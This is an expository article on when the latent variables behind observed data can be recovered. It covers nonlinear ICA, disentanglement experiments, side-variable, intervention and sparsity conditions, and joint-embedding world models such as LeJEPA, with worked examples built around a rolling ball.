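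The proof borrows the rotational symmetry of Gaussian variables and lends it to every other distribution. Take variables that are uniform between 0 and 1. Let Φ be the function that turns a value of a standard Gaussian variable into its percentile, applied to each coordinate separately. Let A be an orthogonal matrix without any zero entries, such as a rotation of the plane by any angle that is not a multiple of 90 degrees. Define

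f(u) = Φ(A Φ⁻¹(u)).

1. Φ⁻¹ turns the independent uniform variables into independent standard Gaussians.
2. A rotates them, and they remain independent standard Gaussians.
3. Φ turns them back into independent uniform variables.

Every step is invertible, so f is too, and the joint distribution at the end is the one at the start. For the derivatives, write w = AΦ⁻¹(u) and let φ be the Gaussian density. The chain rule gives

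∂fᵢ/∂uⱼ = Aᵢⱼ φ(wᵢ) / φ(Φ⁻¹(uⱼ)).

Because φ is always positive and A has no zero entries, no derivative is zero. There are infinitely many such matrices, so there are infinitely many such functions. If the original variables are not uniform, we first convert each to its percentile, then convert back at the end.

For example, a ball at 0.9 metres moving at 5 metres per second has z = (0.9, 0.5) when its position and velocity are expressed as percentiles. The corresponding Gaussian values are (1.28, 0). Rotating these by 45 degrees gives (0.91, 0.91), and converting back to percentiles gives f(z) = (0.82, 0.82). If only the velocity changes, to 9 metres per second, z becomes (0.9, 0.9) and f(z) becomes (0.50, 0.97), so both new variables change. Over all balls, however, the new pair fills the unit square as evenly as the old pair did.

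Replacing the observation map g with g∘f⁻¹ completes the argument. The new map turns f(z) into the same image that g made from z, so a world with latent variables z and a world with latent variables f(z) produce the same images equally often. An encoder that is disentangled with respect to z is entangled with respect to f(z), and no number of unlabelled images can determine which set of variables is the true one.

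The theorem as stated applies only to independent latent variables, though Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result for dependent ones. Gresele and colleagues note that Darmois's construction already implies such a result. If each observation is a separate draw from the same distribution, assuming a fixed distribution for the latent variables is not enough to identify them, whether or not they are independent.

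### Twelve thousand trained models

Locatello and colleagues also tested whether the methods of the time worked in practice despite the theorem. All six methods were variants of the variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of an encoder that compresses an image into a few numbers and a decoder that reconstructs the image from them. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the encoder when its outputs stray from independent standard Gaussians. One variant, the β-VAE, maximises

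E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)),

where q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution over latent values for the image x, p(z) is the standard Gaussian, and KL measures the gap between them. Raising β above 1 strengthens the pressure towards independent coordinates. The other five variants apply similar pressure in different ways.

The researchers used seven data sets of simple images, such as small white shapes and three-dimensional cars, for which they knew the true factors. They trained each method on each data set at six regularisation strengths (settings like β) and with 50 random seeds, for a total of 12,600 models. All models had the same architecture and ten latent coordinates. The researchers then compared each model with the true factors using six measures of disentanglement. For one measure, they held a true factor fixed while the others varied, found the coordinate that varied least,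 and checked how reliably that coordinate revealed which factor was fixed.

On average, the choice of method accounted for only 37% of the variance in scores. Method and regularisation strength together accounted for 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. With a lucky seed, a run with a bad setting often outscored an unlucky run with a good one.

Researchers could not recognise the lucky runs without labels. Quantities that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, showed no clear relation to disentanglement. The researchers also took the settings that had scored best in one case and reused them in another. When only the seed changed, the reused settings did at least as well as a randomly picked model 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% on a different data set, and to 54.9%, little better than chance, when the measure of disentanglement was different too.

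Disentangled models also did not reliably need fewer labelled examples for later tasks. Locatello and colleagues compared a classifier's accuracy after training on 100 labelled examples with its accuracy after 10,000, and higher disentanglement scores did not consistently narrow the gap. They warned against drawing strong conclusions from this because few of their models were well disentangled. In *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), they listed later studies that found disentanglement useful for fairness, abstract visual reasoning and robotics. Their extended study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), covered more than 14,000 models and eight data sets. It again found that good models are hard to recognise without labels, and it also found that measures of disentanglement sometimes disagree.

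We would expect the seed to have this influence if many solutions fit equally well and training reached one of them by chance, but the experiment doesn't isolate this cause. Stronger penalties made random samples from the encoder less correlated, but they generally made its mean outputs, which researchers use as the representation, more correlated. Many of these models therefore failed to produce even uncorrelated coordinates, which is a different failure from producing independent but wrong coordinates.

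### From the theorem to a trained network

One premise of the case against reading a network's world model is that training does not determine which of several equivalent descriptions the network learns. The 2019 theorem shows only that the distribution of observations does not determine this. It applies to methods that use only this distribution and must work for every possible observation map. Each such method fails in some possible world, but not necessarily in the actual one. Darmois's construction, for example, recovers the ball's position and velocity perfectly if it always begins with the earlier frame. It would fail in a world whose true variables were the other independent pair, but we have no reason to think that balls work that way.

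Locatello and colleagues write that their theorem does not make recovering the underlying variables impossible in practice, since real data may have structure that a suitable method can exploit. The method needs a bias toward particular solutions, and those solutions must be the true ones for the data. Their commentary adds that a model may naturally converge to the true z instead of f(z). A consistent bias that does not suit the data gives statistical but not structural identifiability.

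A general preference for simple networks may not be enough. Suppose the latent variables are standard Gaussians, as VAEs usually assume, and the decoder begins by multiplying them by a matrix W. If A rotates the latent variables, the decoder can compensate by using WAᵀ. This matrix has the same size and sum of squares as W, so a penalty on squared weights is the same for both. The bias has to treat the coordinate axes differently from other directions. A standard VAE's encoder has such a bias because it adds independent noise to each coordinate, and a rotation would usually make that noise correlated. But the large effect of the seed in the experiment suggests that this bias was too weak to fix the axes reliably.

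Another response is to restrict the observation map. Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja describe two early examples. If the sources mix linearly and each sensor then distorts its own signal, the ambiguity usually shrinks back to the order, scale and sign of the sources. If there are two sources and the map preserves angles, the sources are determined up to a rotation, given some further assumptions. They call the model with distorting sensors reasonable for many signal-processing tasks but somewhat arbitrary in general.

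Gresele and colleagues propose a restriction with a more general motivation. At a party, the speakers do not choose their positions so as to fine-tune how their voices combine in the microphones. They therefore assume that the sources influence the observations in perpendicular directions, meaning that the columns of g's matrix of partial derivatives J are orthogonal. Equivalently,

|det J| = ‖∂g/∂s₁‖ · ‖∂g/∂s₂‖ · … · ‖∂g/∂sₙ‖.

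The paper shows that this condition excludes a large class of the known counterexamples, but does not prove that only the true sources remain. In experiments, training with a penalty based on this condition recovered the sources better than training without the penalty.

The condition holds in some worlds, but not in the ball's. A change in p moves both x₁ and x₂, while a change in v moves only x₂, so the columns of J are (1, 1) and (0, 0.1). The determinant is 0.1, but the product of the column lengths is about 0.14. A method that required perpendicular influences would therefore reject the true position and velocity.

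The remaining option is to use more of the data, including the order of the observations. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that Darmois's construction ignores this order and treats each observation as a separate draw. A film of the ball contains more information than the same frames in shuffled pairs, because the variables must be independent of each other across different moments as well as within each one.

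## Assumptions about the data that make the variables recoverable

In a long film of rolling balls, the balls might start close together and roll at similar speeds during the first hour, then vary much more in starting point or speed later. Such changes help identify the latent variables, because a wrong pair of variables that is independent in one part of the film is usually dependent in another. Theorists have also used interventions, sparse connections between latent variables and sensors, and data sets filtered for a concept. Most of their theorems leave only the order of the variables and a separate nonlinear rescaling of each undetermined, which is the second row of the earlier table of ambiguities.

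### Two Gaussian variables in three segments

Measure the ball's position p and velocity v from their averages, in standard units. Suppose that both are Gaussian, and independent of each other, in each of three segments of the film:

| Segment | Variance of p | Variance of v |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 4 |

In segment A alone, p and v can't be distinguished from a rotated pair such as y₁ = (p + v)/√2 and y₂ = (p − v)/√2. The covariance of the rotated pair is half the difference between the variances of p and v, which is 0 in segment A but 1 in segment B. Since y₁ and y₂ each have variance 3 in segment B, their correlation there is ⅓, so they are no longer independent. For a rotation by any angle θ, the size of the covariance in segment B is 2|sin θ cos θ|, which is zero only at multiples of 90 degrees, where the rotation only swaps the variables or flips their signs.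 If both variances had risen to 4, no rotation could have been detected, so the variances must change by different factors.

This is enough if the only doubt concerns a rotation. If the observation map g can be any smooth invertible function, two segments are too few. The density of an observation x equals the density of the state behind it, divided by the factor by which g stretches volume near that state. Nobody knows this factor, but it is the same in every segment, so it cancels when we compare segments:

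log p_B(x) − log p_A(x) = ⅜p² + ¼v² − 1.04.

The comparison shows which ellipse in the position–velocity plane the state lies on, but not where on the ellipse it lies. One could slide all the states round their ellipses, at speeds chosen to leave the distribution in both segments unchanged, and the resulting variables would fit just as well. Segment C adds a second equation:

log p_C(x) − log p_A(x) = ¼p² + ⅜v² − 1.04.

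Together the two equations determine p² and v². If the variances, and therefore the coefficients, are unknown, the equations still give two linear mixtures of p² and v². Linear ICA can separate them because p² and v² are independent and neither is Gaussian. The signs are also recoverable, apart from the choice of which direction to call positive, because the observations with p = 0 divide the others into two regions, one for each sign of p.

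### Side variables

Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, turned this argument into a training method. A network is trained to predict which segment a single observation came from. For each segment, the last layer computes a weighted sum of the network's features. With unlimited data, segments of equal length and the best possible predictions, these sums equal the log-ratios above. The features must therefore be linear mixtures of p² and v², and linear ICA can then separate them.

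One theorem covers n independent sources whose log-density in segment τ is λᵢ(τ)q(sᵢ) plus a constant, where q is a fixed function such as −s²/2. It requires the matrix with entries λᵢ(τ) − λᵢ(1) to have rank n, which takes at least n + 1 segments. If q depends only on the size of s and always increases or always decreases with it, the sources are identifiable up to their order and a monotonic rescaling of each.

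Hyvärinen and Morioka tested the method on 20 artificial sources mixed by neural networks of varying depth. When the mixing was nonlinear, their method recovered the sources reasonably well, while the three methods they compared it with failed. Recovery improved with more segments and got harder with deeper mixing networks. They also trained the method on magnetic brain recordings from nine resting volunteers. A simple classifier could tell whether a volunteer was hearing, seeing or feeling a stimulus, or resting, more accurately from the learned features than from other methods' features. Nobody knows the true sources in a brain, so this result doesn't show that the features match them.

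Time segments are one example of a side variable u, an observed label that changes the distribution of the latent variables. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, proved a general theorem for such labels and built it into a variational autoencoder. They assume that the latent variables are independent once u is known, and that each has a density of the form

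p(zᵢ | u) = Qᵢ(zᵢ) exp(λᵢ₁(u)Tᵢ₁(zᵢ) + … + λᵢₖ(u)Tᵢₖ(zᵢ)) / Zᵢ(u).

Here the functions T describe the features of the distribution that can vary, the coefficients λ weight them in condition u, and Z makes the total probability 1. For a Gaussian whose mean and variance both change, k = 2 and the functions are z and z². If the coefficients in nk + 1 conditions differ in linearly independent ways, the data determine the values of T up to an affine map. Further assumptions about T reduce the ambiguity to reordering and separate rescaling.

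The number of conditions seriously limits how many latent variables can be identified. *Nonlinear ICA Using Volume-Preserving Transformations* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) applies the formula to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with ten labels. Ten labels can identify at most four Gaussian latent variables, but handwriting clearly varies in more than four ways. How the conditions differ also matters. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that if only the means of the Gaussians change, the latent variables stay ambiguous up to a rotation, however many conditions there are. This is because a rotation changes only the means when the variances are equal.

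Yang and colleagues cut the requirement to two conditions by assuming that g preserves volume. The stretching factor is then 1, so the density in one segment is informative without comparing it to another. In the ball example, the density in segment A gives p² + v², which places the state on a circle. The circle crosses the ellipse from segment B in at most four points, and these differ only in the signs of p and v. A real camera does not preserve volume, though, because a centimetre of movement covers fewer pixels when the ball is further away.

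Sometimes the analyst does not need to observe the side variable. *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues) assumes that the latent variables are Gaussian within each of several hidden classes and that g is an invertible, piecewise linear network. The latent variables are then identifiable up to a linear map, and slightly stronger assumptions leave only their order, scale and shift undetermined. Hyvärinen's *Publications* lists a 2020 method that infers the time segments itself.

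The training text of a language model has many candidate side variables, such as dates, languages and websites. An analyst can count them and check that a classifier tells them apart. It is doubtful, though, that the underlying variables are independent given the side variable. If the side variable is the website, for example, topic and tone would have to be unrelated within each site, and on a news site they plainly are related. Text also consists of discrete symbols, and a correction to the paper by Khemakhem and colleagues withdraws its claim for discrete data.

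### States that follow rules

Methods that assume independent latent variables fit a physical system badly, because its variables influence one another over time. The ball's velocity now determines its position a moment later. Hızlı, Yıldız and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Latent State Transitions in Non-Linear Dynamical Systems*, therefore look for independence in what is new at each moment. Their model has K state variables z and K noise variables s, with

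z_t = f(z_{t−1}, s_t),

where f is the rule that updates the state. One of their examples is a pole balancing on a cart, with wind as the noise.

They make four assumptions.

1. The observation map is injective, and two successive states determine the noise between them.
2. Each noise variable affects only one state variable, and the noise variables are independent once a side variable u is known.
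3. There are at least 2K values of u that change the distribution of the next state in linearly independent ways.
4. The same is true of the distribution of the noise.

The second assumption is that the current state variables are independent of each other given the previous state and u. Changes in u can then reveal that a set of variables is wrong, much as the film segments did. The first three assumptions identify the states up to order and a separate rescaling of each. This result builds on earlier work by Yao and others. The fourth assumption identifies the noise to the same degree, along with the rule f.

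This is much stronger than the internal model principle from control theory, which determines the state only up to a change of coordinates that can mix all the variables. Here, each learned variable corresponds to one true variable, and the learned rule corresponds to the true rule. In experiments, Hızlı and colleagues recovered the states almost perfectly, using labels that showed which regime each sequence came from.

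According to the paper, the theorem fails if the wind is the same in every environment. It also fails for the ball, whose position has no noise variable of its own because a gust changes position only by changing velocity. The same is true of many mechanical systems, since forces act on positions through velocities. Someone running a simulator can add separate noise to every state variable and vary it at will. For text, it is hard even to say what the states and the noise would be.

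### Interventions

An intervention replaces the process that sets one variable and leaves the other processes unchanged. Interventions are a central tool of causal representation learning, which tries to recover latent variables and the causal relations between them. They can make latent variables identifiable even when those variables are not independent.

Suppose the track slopes, so that a ball's position influences its speed. An experimenter now launches balls at random speeds, whatever their position. In one set of launches, v is Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1, and in a second set its mean is −1. The distribution of positions is the same in both sets, so it cancels along with the stretching factor:

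log p₁(x) − log p₂(x) = 2v.

The comparison yields the velocity directly, however the camera transforms the picture. If the experimenter does not know the two means, the scale and zero point remain unknown.

A single set of launches would not be enough, because comparing it with the undisturbed film gives log p₁(v) − log p(v | p), which still depends on position. Position needs only one intervention, because no other latent variable causes it. This method therefore needs between d and 2d interventional data sets for d latent variables, and the experimenter must know which sets concern the same variable. Each intervention must also remove the influence of the variable's causes. If the experimenter only gives every ball a push, its speed still depends on its position, and the comparison yields a mixture of speed and position.

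*Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) reports that most guarantees in the field require about as many environments as there are latent variables. A system with 1,000 latent variables would need about 1,000 suitable data sets. Simulators and automated laboratories might supply them. Text on the internet describes a huge number of interventions, such as drug trials and price changes, but nobody has sorted it by which latent variable each intervention altered.

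### Restrictions on how the world produces data

The remaining route needs no labels or experiments, but it restricts the observation map. Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, assume that each latent variable influences only some of the observed variables. More exactly, for each latent variable there must be a set of observed variables whose only common influence is that latent variable.

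Suppose a room has three lamps and three light sensors. Sensor 1 detects lamps a and b, sensor 2 detects b and c, and sensor 3 detects a and c. Lamp a is the only lamp that affects both sensor 1 and sensor 3, and each of the other lamps is also the only one shared by some pair of sensors, so the condition holds. The matrix of influences has six non-zero entries out of nine. If we mix the lamps' brightnesses into new variables, the new matrix usually has more non-zero entries. Zheng and colleagues therefore choose the sparsest model that fits the data. They prove that this model recovers the true variables, up to their order and a separate rescaling of each, provided that the variables are independent and the influences vary enough from state to state. With extra conditions, sparsity can also identify Gaussian sources in a linear mixture, which linear ICA cannot do.

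The ball's two frame positions do not meet this condition. The first frame depends on p alone, but the second depends on both p and the velocity v, so no set of frames has v as its only common influence. Darmois's construction, starting from the later frame, gives a wrong solution in which the later frame depends on one variable and the earlier frame on two, so it is exactly as sparse as the right one.

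Gresele and colleagues propose restricting the latent variables' influences to be perpendicular, which still allows every latent variable to affect every observed one. Nguyen and Fu (2025) note in *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* that this restriction guarantees only local identifiability, meaning that no other solution lies arbitrarily close to the true one, though there may be others further away. They also find exact perpendicularity hard to justify and regard sparsity as a stringent assumption.

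Their own condition concerns the gradients of the observed variables. Each gradient lists how strongly one observed variable responds to each latent variable. With two latent variables, each gradient is a point in a plane. These points must lie inside a diamond whose corners are on the axes, and they must be spread out enough that the region they enclose contains the largest ellipse that fits in the diamond. A more technical condition limits where the region may touch that ellipse. In practice, every latent variable should dominate at least two observed variables, raising one and lowering the other. With d latent variables, this requires at least 2d observed ones, which is easy to satisfy with images.

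Nguyen and Fu find the latent variables by training a network to reconstruct the data while making the volume spanned by the influences as large as possible, with a cap on the sum of the absolute values of each gradient's entries. Suppose the four gradients are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the cap is 1. If we rotate the latent variables by 45 degrees, each gradient has two entries with absolute value 0.71, which sum to 1.41. Shrinking every gradient to meet the cap reduces the squared volume from 4 to 1, so the training objective favors the unrotated variables. This argument holds even if the latent variables are not independent.

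For the ball, however, the method picks out variables that many readers would not want. Moving the ball right in only one frame brightens some of that frame's pixels and darkens others, and leaves the other frame unchanged. The ball's positions in the two frames therefore satisfy the condition, but its position and velocity do not, so the method would return p and p + 0.1v.

### Recovering only chosen concepts

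A reader who cares about five concepts does not need all 1,000 latent variables. Rajendran and colleagues define a simple concept as a direction a in the space of latent variables z, and its value for an observation as the inner product ⟨a, z⟩. For example, a might stand for redness, and the value for how red the object in a picture is. They assume that someone starts with a base data set and makes further data sets by filtering it for particular values of the concepts, with some error. If p(z) is the base distribution, filtering for value b gives

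p_b(z) ∝ p(z) exp(−(b − ⟨a, z⟩)²/2σ²),

where σ measures how imprecise the filter is. A filter may also select for several concepts at once.

To see how this works for one concept, compare two filtered sets of pictures, one selected for redness near b₁ and the other for redness near b₂. The base distribution and the stretching factor cancel, as do the squared terms:

log p_b₁(x) − log p_b₂(x) = (b₁ − b₂)⟨a, z⟩/σ² + constant.

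The comparison therefore measures redness up to scale and shift, no matter how complicated the rest of the picture is.

The theorem extends this to n linearly independent concepts. The filtered sets must combine the concepts in n linearly independent ways, their target values must not be specially balanced, and for any ordered pair of concepts some set must select for the first but not the second. Each concept's value is then identifiable up to scale and shift, though the order of the concepts remains unknown. The theorem requires at least n + 2 data sets, including the base set, which is typically enough. Five concepts therefore require about seven data sets, even with 1,000 latent variables. The proof technique of Khemakhem and colleagues would require 2n + 1 data sets, or eleven for five concepts.

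In tests on artificial data, Rajendran and colleagues trained a network to tell each filtered set from the base set. They tried two concepts among three latent variables, three among four, and four among eight. With nonlinear mixing, the learned values explained 94% to 97% of the variance in the true values. The average correlation between each true concept and its best match was 0.96 in the smallest case and 0.87 in the largest.

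In their experiment on a language model, Rajendran and colleagues assumed that LLaMA, with 7 billion parameters, already represented truthfulness along a straight line, and they changed its activations to make its answers more truthful. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions rose from 25.7% to 29.5%, compared with 28.8% for an existing technique of the same kind. The change also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The gain is small, and it does not show that the model's training data met the conditions of the theorem. They suggest that such data are diverse enough to essentially meet them, but websites are not filtered copies of one base distribution, and they differ in far more than a few concepts.

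People must be able to recognise a concept at least roughly to filter for it, so the approach can't reveal a concept nobody thought to look for.

### How much data the theorems imply

Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, derives a bound on the number of samples that side-variable methods need. Let ε be 1 minus the average correlation between each true variable and its best match. To keep the error below ε with probability 1 − δ, the number of samples must grow as

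n = Θ((d + log(1/δ)) / (ε²Δ)),

where Θ hides constant factors, d is the number of latent variables and Δ is the smallest statistical difference (KL divergence) between any two conditions. Halving the error takes four times as much data, and doubling the number of variables takes about twice as much. From simulations, Jiang suggests about 500d/Δ samples for an error of 0.1. For 1,000 latent variables and conditions with Δ = 0.01, this would be 50 million samples, which is not many by the standards of large networks. However, the identifiability theorems require more conditions as d grows, and adding conditions can only lower Δ or leave it unchanged.

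Jiang's experiments give little reason to trust these numbers. With ten latent variables, the error should have fallen by more than three-quarters as the sample grew from 500 to 10,000, but it barely fell in the best of 15 training set-ups. Jiang reports that 5,000 samples were enough for an error of 0.1 in one experiment, but another with the same sample size, number of variables and Δ had errors between 0.53 and 0.65, and longer training mostly made them worse. Jiang attributes the gap to training not reaching the best solution. When training started near the true solution, the error fell with more data, but only from 0.58 to 0.51.

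The bound also seems to assume too little about the conditions. It requires only that they differ, so it would cover Gaussians that differ only in their means, where the variables can be recovered only up to a rotation, however much data there is. The formula is therefore best read as an estimate for cases in which the variables are identifiable and training succeeds.

### Whether anyone can test the assumptions

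| Assumption | Remaining ambiguity | Where it could hold |
|---|---|---|
| Independent variables whose distributions change across n + 1 or more known segments | Order and separate rescaling | Brain recordings, video, financial data |
| Independent Gaussians whose means alone change | Rotation or reflection, if the variances are equal | Groups that differ only in their averages |
| Two conditions and a map that preserves volume | Order and separate rescaling | Systems designed to preserve volume |
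| Separate, changing noise for each state variable | Order and separate rescaling, for both states and rules | Simulators |
| Interventions that each set one variable | Order and separate rescaling | Simulators, randomised experiments |
| Sparse influence | Order and separate rescaling | Scenes of separate objects, short-range sensors |
| Perpendicular influences | No close rivals, but perhaps distant ones | Sources whose effects nobody has tuned to each other |
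| Diverse influence | Order and separate rescaling | Data with many more observed than latent variables |
| Data sets filtered by concept | Order, scale and shift for the chosen concepts; no guarantee for the rest | Collections that people have curated |

Most of these assumptions concern unobserved quantities. Yang and colleagues write that restrictions on the sources are often hard to satisfy or even verify. If an analyst must assume a structure to find the variables, finding variables with that structure might seem to prove nothing.

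Some tests are still possible when there are more data than the theorem needs. For linear mixtures of Gaussian variables from two segments, some linear transformation always makes the outputs uncorrelated in both, so the data can never contradict the assumption that the variables are independent. With three segments, usually no single transformation works for all of them unless the assumption is true, and each further segment provides another test.

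An assumption can pass every such test and still lead to variables other than the ones a reader has in mind, as the two frame positions do under diverse influence. The uniqueness part of the theorem still holds in that case, so all models of the assumed kind that reproduce the data, if any exist, agree up to the stated ambiguity, whatever process generated the data. A false assumption can therefore give statistical identifiability, though not structural identifiability.

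The objection is much weaker against interventions and filters, because these are facts about how someone collected the data. The experimenter knows that the launch speeds were random without having to infer it from the film. An analyst can also collect such data after training. If a network's activations retain all the information about the ball's state, they are an injective function of that state, just as the pixels are, and the same argument applies to them. The analyst could show the network the two sets of launches, train a classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart, and read v from the classifier's log-odds, without needing a speed label for any film. This would show how to compute velocity from the activations, but not whether the network itself does so.

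## World models trained to predict their own representations

A network that predicts the next frame of a film pixel by pixel must use capacity on details such as the grain of a wooden track. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts representations instead. During training it receives two related views of a scene, such as two nearby frames, and learns to predict the representation of one from that of the other. Klindt and colleagues proved that one version, LeJEPA, recovers a world's latent variables up to a rotation or reflection, provided that the variables are Gaussian and change over time in a particular way. The method needs only pairs of related views, without labelled segments or interventions. Later work extends the result to worlds with actions and, under further conditions, undoes the rotation.

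### The two training terms

A network could match the representations of related views perfectly by giving every input the same representation, a failure called collapse. LeJEPA, which Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun introduced in 2025, prevents collapse with a second training term that pushes the representation's coordinates towards independent standard Gaussians.

Let z and z′ be the latent states behind the two views, and let h be the map from latent state to representation. In idealised form, training minimises

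E‖h(z′) − h(z)‖², subject to h(z) ~ N(0, I).

The constraint fixes the average length of the representations, so the loss equals 2N − 2(c₁ + … + c_N), where N is the number of coordinates and cᵢ is the correlation of coordinate i between the two views. Training therefore favours coordinates that are predictable from one view to the other.

The theorem assumes N independent standard Gaussian latent variables, all of which change by the same rule:

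z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η.

Here η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. For example, suppose two balls lie in separate shallow troughs. Random knocks push them, and the slopes pull them back towards the centre. If ρ = 0.9, a ball 1 unit right of centre will on average be 0.9 units right in the next view, with a standard deviation of 0.44. The camera may distort the scene in any nonlinear way that an encoder can undo. The representation must have exactly as many coordinates as there are latent variables.

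### Why nonlinear coordinates are harder to predict

A ball's position z has a correlation of 0.9 between the two views. The square of its position is less predictable. Averaging over the noise gives

E[z′² − 1 | z] = ρ²z² + (1 − ρ²) − 1 = ρ²(z² − 1),

so the correlation of z² − 1 between views is only ρ² = 0.81. This function is one of the Hermite polynomials, which begin z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and are uncorrelated with one another when z is Gaussian. The polynomial of degree k has a correlation of ρᵏ, so with ρ = 0.9 the sequence runs 0.9, 0.81, 0.73, 0.66. Products of variables follow the same rule. For example, z₁z₂ has degree 2 and a correlation of 0.81.

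Any coordinate with mean 0 and variance 1 is a weighted sum of these polynomials and their products. Let w_k be the share of the coordinate's variance that comes from terms of degree k. Terms of different degrees do not correlate across views, so the coordinate's correlation is

w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + … ≤ ρ.

The two sides are equal only if w₁ = 1, which means that the coordinate is linear in the latent variables.

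For example, suppose a coordinate equals z when the ball is more than 1 unit from the centre and −z when it is closer. Its distribution is still Gaussian, so the Gaussian term does not penalise the distortion. But only 36% of its variance is linear and the rest has degree 3 or higher, so its correlation is at most 0.36 × 0.9 + 0.64 × 0.73 = 0.79, compared with 0.9 for z. The matching term therefore favours z. The whirlpool-like twist in the first section's table can also leave a Gaussian distribution unchanged, but the matching term rules it out for the same reason.

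Once every coordinate is linear, the Gaussian constraint forces the weights to form an orthogonal matrix Q, so h(z) = Qz. The lowest possible loss is 2(1 − ρ)N, or 0.4 for the two balls. The representation also changes over time by the same rule as the latent variables. Training cannot determine Q, because the mixture (z₁ + z₂)/√2 has the same correlation as z₁, 0.9. Recovery is possible only because the distribution is Gaussian, although the symmetry of that distribution makes linear ICA fail.

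Klindt and colleagues tested the theorem in simulations with up to 4,096 latent variables. With 2,048 variables, a linear map from the representation explained more than 99.9% of the variance in the true variables, compared with 77% for a linear map from the raw observations. With 4,096 variables, the variance explained from the representation fell to 66%, but it recovered to 99.9% when they raised the batch size from 256 to 1,024. These results support the training objective, but they do not show that an ordinary network could learn to invert an unfamiliar observation map, because the encoder's architecture was chosen to match the inverse of the simulated one.

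### What a rotation leaves unread

A linear probe can still recover any labelled variable. Without noise, N suitable labelled examples are enough to fix the probe's weights, so two labelled frames would be enough for either ball. An affine ambiguity would require one more example.

Without labels, however, an analyst cannot tell which directions in the plane of representations correspond to the two variables, because every pair of perpendicular directions fits equally well. A variable that nobody labeled stays mixed with the others.

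A planner does not need to know which direction in the learned state encodes which variable if rotating the state leaves the cost of a plan unchanged. Distance to a goal is unchanged when the planner encodes a picture of the goal with the same encoder, because the rotation Q then applies to both the state z and the goal z*, and ‖Qz − Qz*‖ = ‖z − z*‖. A cost that penalises moving a knife more than moving a cup does change. Klindt and colleagues point out that an engineer can still use weighted costs by specifying the weights in the learned coordinates. This is mathematically consistent, but the weights then apply to unknown mixtures of the two objects' positions. To penalise moving the knife in particular, the engineer must first find the direction that encodes its position.

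### How far the premises hold

**Gaussian variables.** If the latent variables are not Gaussian, LeJEPA's exact constraint rules out linear recovery immediately, because no invertible linear map turns non-Gaussian variables into Gaussian ones. Klindt and colleagues proved that weakening the constraint does not help. Suppose training requires only that the coordinates be uncorrelated and have variance 1, and that the latent variables change independently, with additive noise and a stable distribution. Over short time steps, the most predictable function φ of a variable with density p satisfies

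K(pφ′)′/p = −λφ,

where K and λ are positive constants. If φ(z) = z, this becomes K(log p)′ = −λz. The logarithm of the density is then a downward parabola, so the variable is Gaussian. For other distributions, the most predictable function of a variable is a nonlinear rescaling that always increases or always decreases.

The Hermite argument also depends on how the ball moves from one step to the next. If the ball's displacement changed sign at each step whenever it was smaller than 1 unit, then shrank and picked up noise as usual, its position would still be Gaussian. But the argument would fail, because position would no longer be the most predictable function in the way the proof requires.

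Klindt and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that task-relevant quantities often aggregate many small influences, which makes them approximately Gaussian. They accept that nobody can establish this from observations alone. The argument is plausible for the position of a jostled ball but not for whether a door is open. Correlation between the variables is a smaller problem, because correlated Gaussian variables are linear mixtures of independent ones. If the variables all still change at the same rate, the encoder recovers them up to an affine map.

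Klindt and colleagues trained encoders on rendered images of a simulated robot arm with two joints, and the results depended heavily on the data. When they drew the joint angles from the Gaussian process in the theorem, a linear map explained 95% of the variance with ρ = 0.99 and 67% with ρ = 0.3. They then used pairs of frames from 10,000 episodes in which a reinforcement-learning policy controlled the arm. On this data, the joint angles explained at most 50% of the variance in the representation. With frames two steps apart, a linear probe explained 73% of the variance in the first joint's angle but only 1% in the second's. With frames eight steps apart, it explained 80% and 78%. The policy's data broke several assumptions at once, since the angles were not Gaussian, wrapped around at their limits and changed at different rates, so the experiment cannot show which violation made the results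 worse.

Nobody knows the true latent variables of photographs. Linear probes for nine annotated properties of images averaged 67.7% accuracy on LeJEPA's representations and 58.9% on those of DINO, another method trained on the same images. LeJEPA's higher accuracy fits the theory, but other differences between the methods could also explain it.

**Equal rates of change.** Suppose the first ball has ρ = 0.99 and the second has ρ = 0.9. The square of the first ball's position has a correlation of 0.99² ≈ 0.98, which is higher than the second ball's 0.9. If the constraint concerns only variances and correlations, an encoder with two coordinates does best by storing the first ball's position and its square and ignoring the second ball. Klindt and colleagues observed this substitution in experiments. To rule it out, the fastest variable must lose its correlation less than twice as quickly as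 the slowest. In this example, the second ball loses it about ten times as quickly as the first.

Different rates can also be useful. Slow feature analysis, an older method, extracts variables one at a time, starting with the slowest, so it can identify each one separately when all the rates differ. In practice the algorithm is fragile and has worked with only about six variables.

**Matching dimension.** In tests with eight latent variables, encoders with fewer than eight outputs recovered some directions of the latent space well and lost the rest. Encoders with more than eight recovered no more than an encoder with eight. An analyst can find the right number without labels by measuring how many directions of the representation carry substantial variance. In the tests, this measure kept pace with the number of outputs up to eight, but not beyond.

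If the camera is not invertible, for example because a screen hides the second ball, no encoder can represent that ball's position. An encoder with two uncorrelated outputs would have to use the spare one for a nonlinear function of the first ball's position, which a reader could mistake for a second variable.

**A global optimum.** Real training stops short of the best solution, and Klindt and colleagues bound the resulting error. Let δ be the amount by which the matching loss exceeds the best value for representations with the same total variance, and let ε measure how far the coordinates' covariance matrix is from the identity. Some rotation Q then satisfies

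E‖h(z) − Qz‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)², where D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)).

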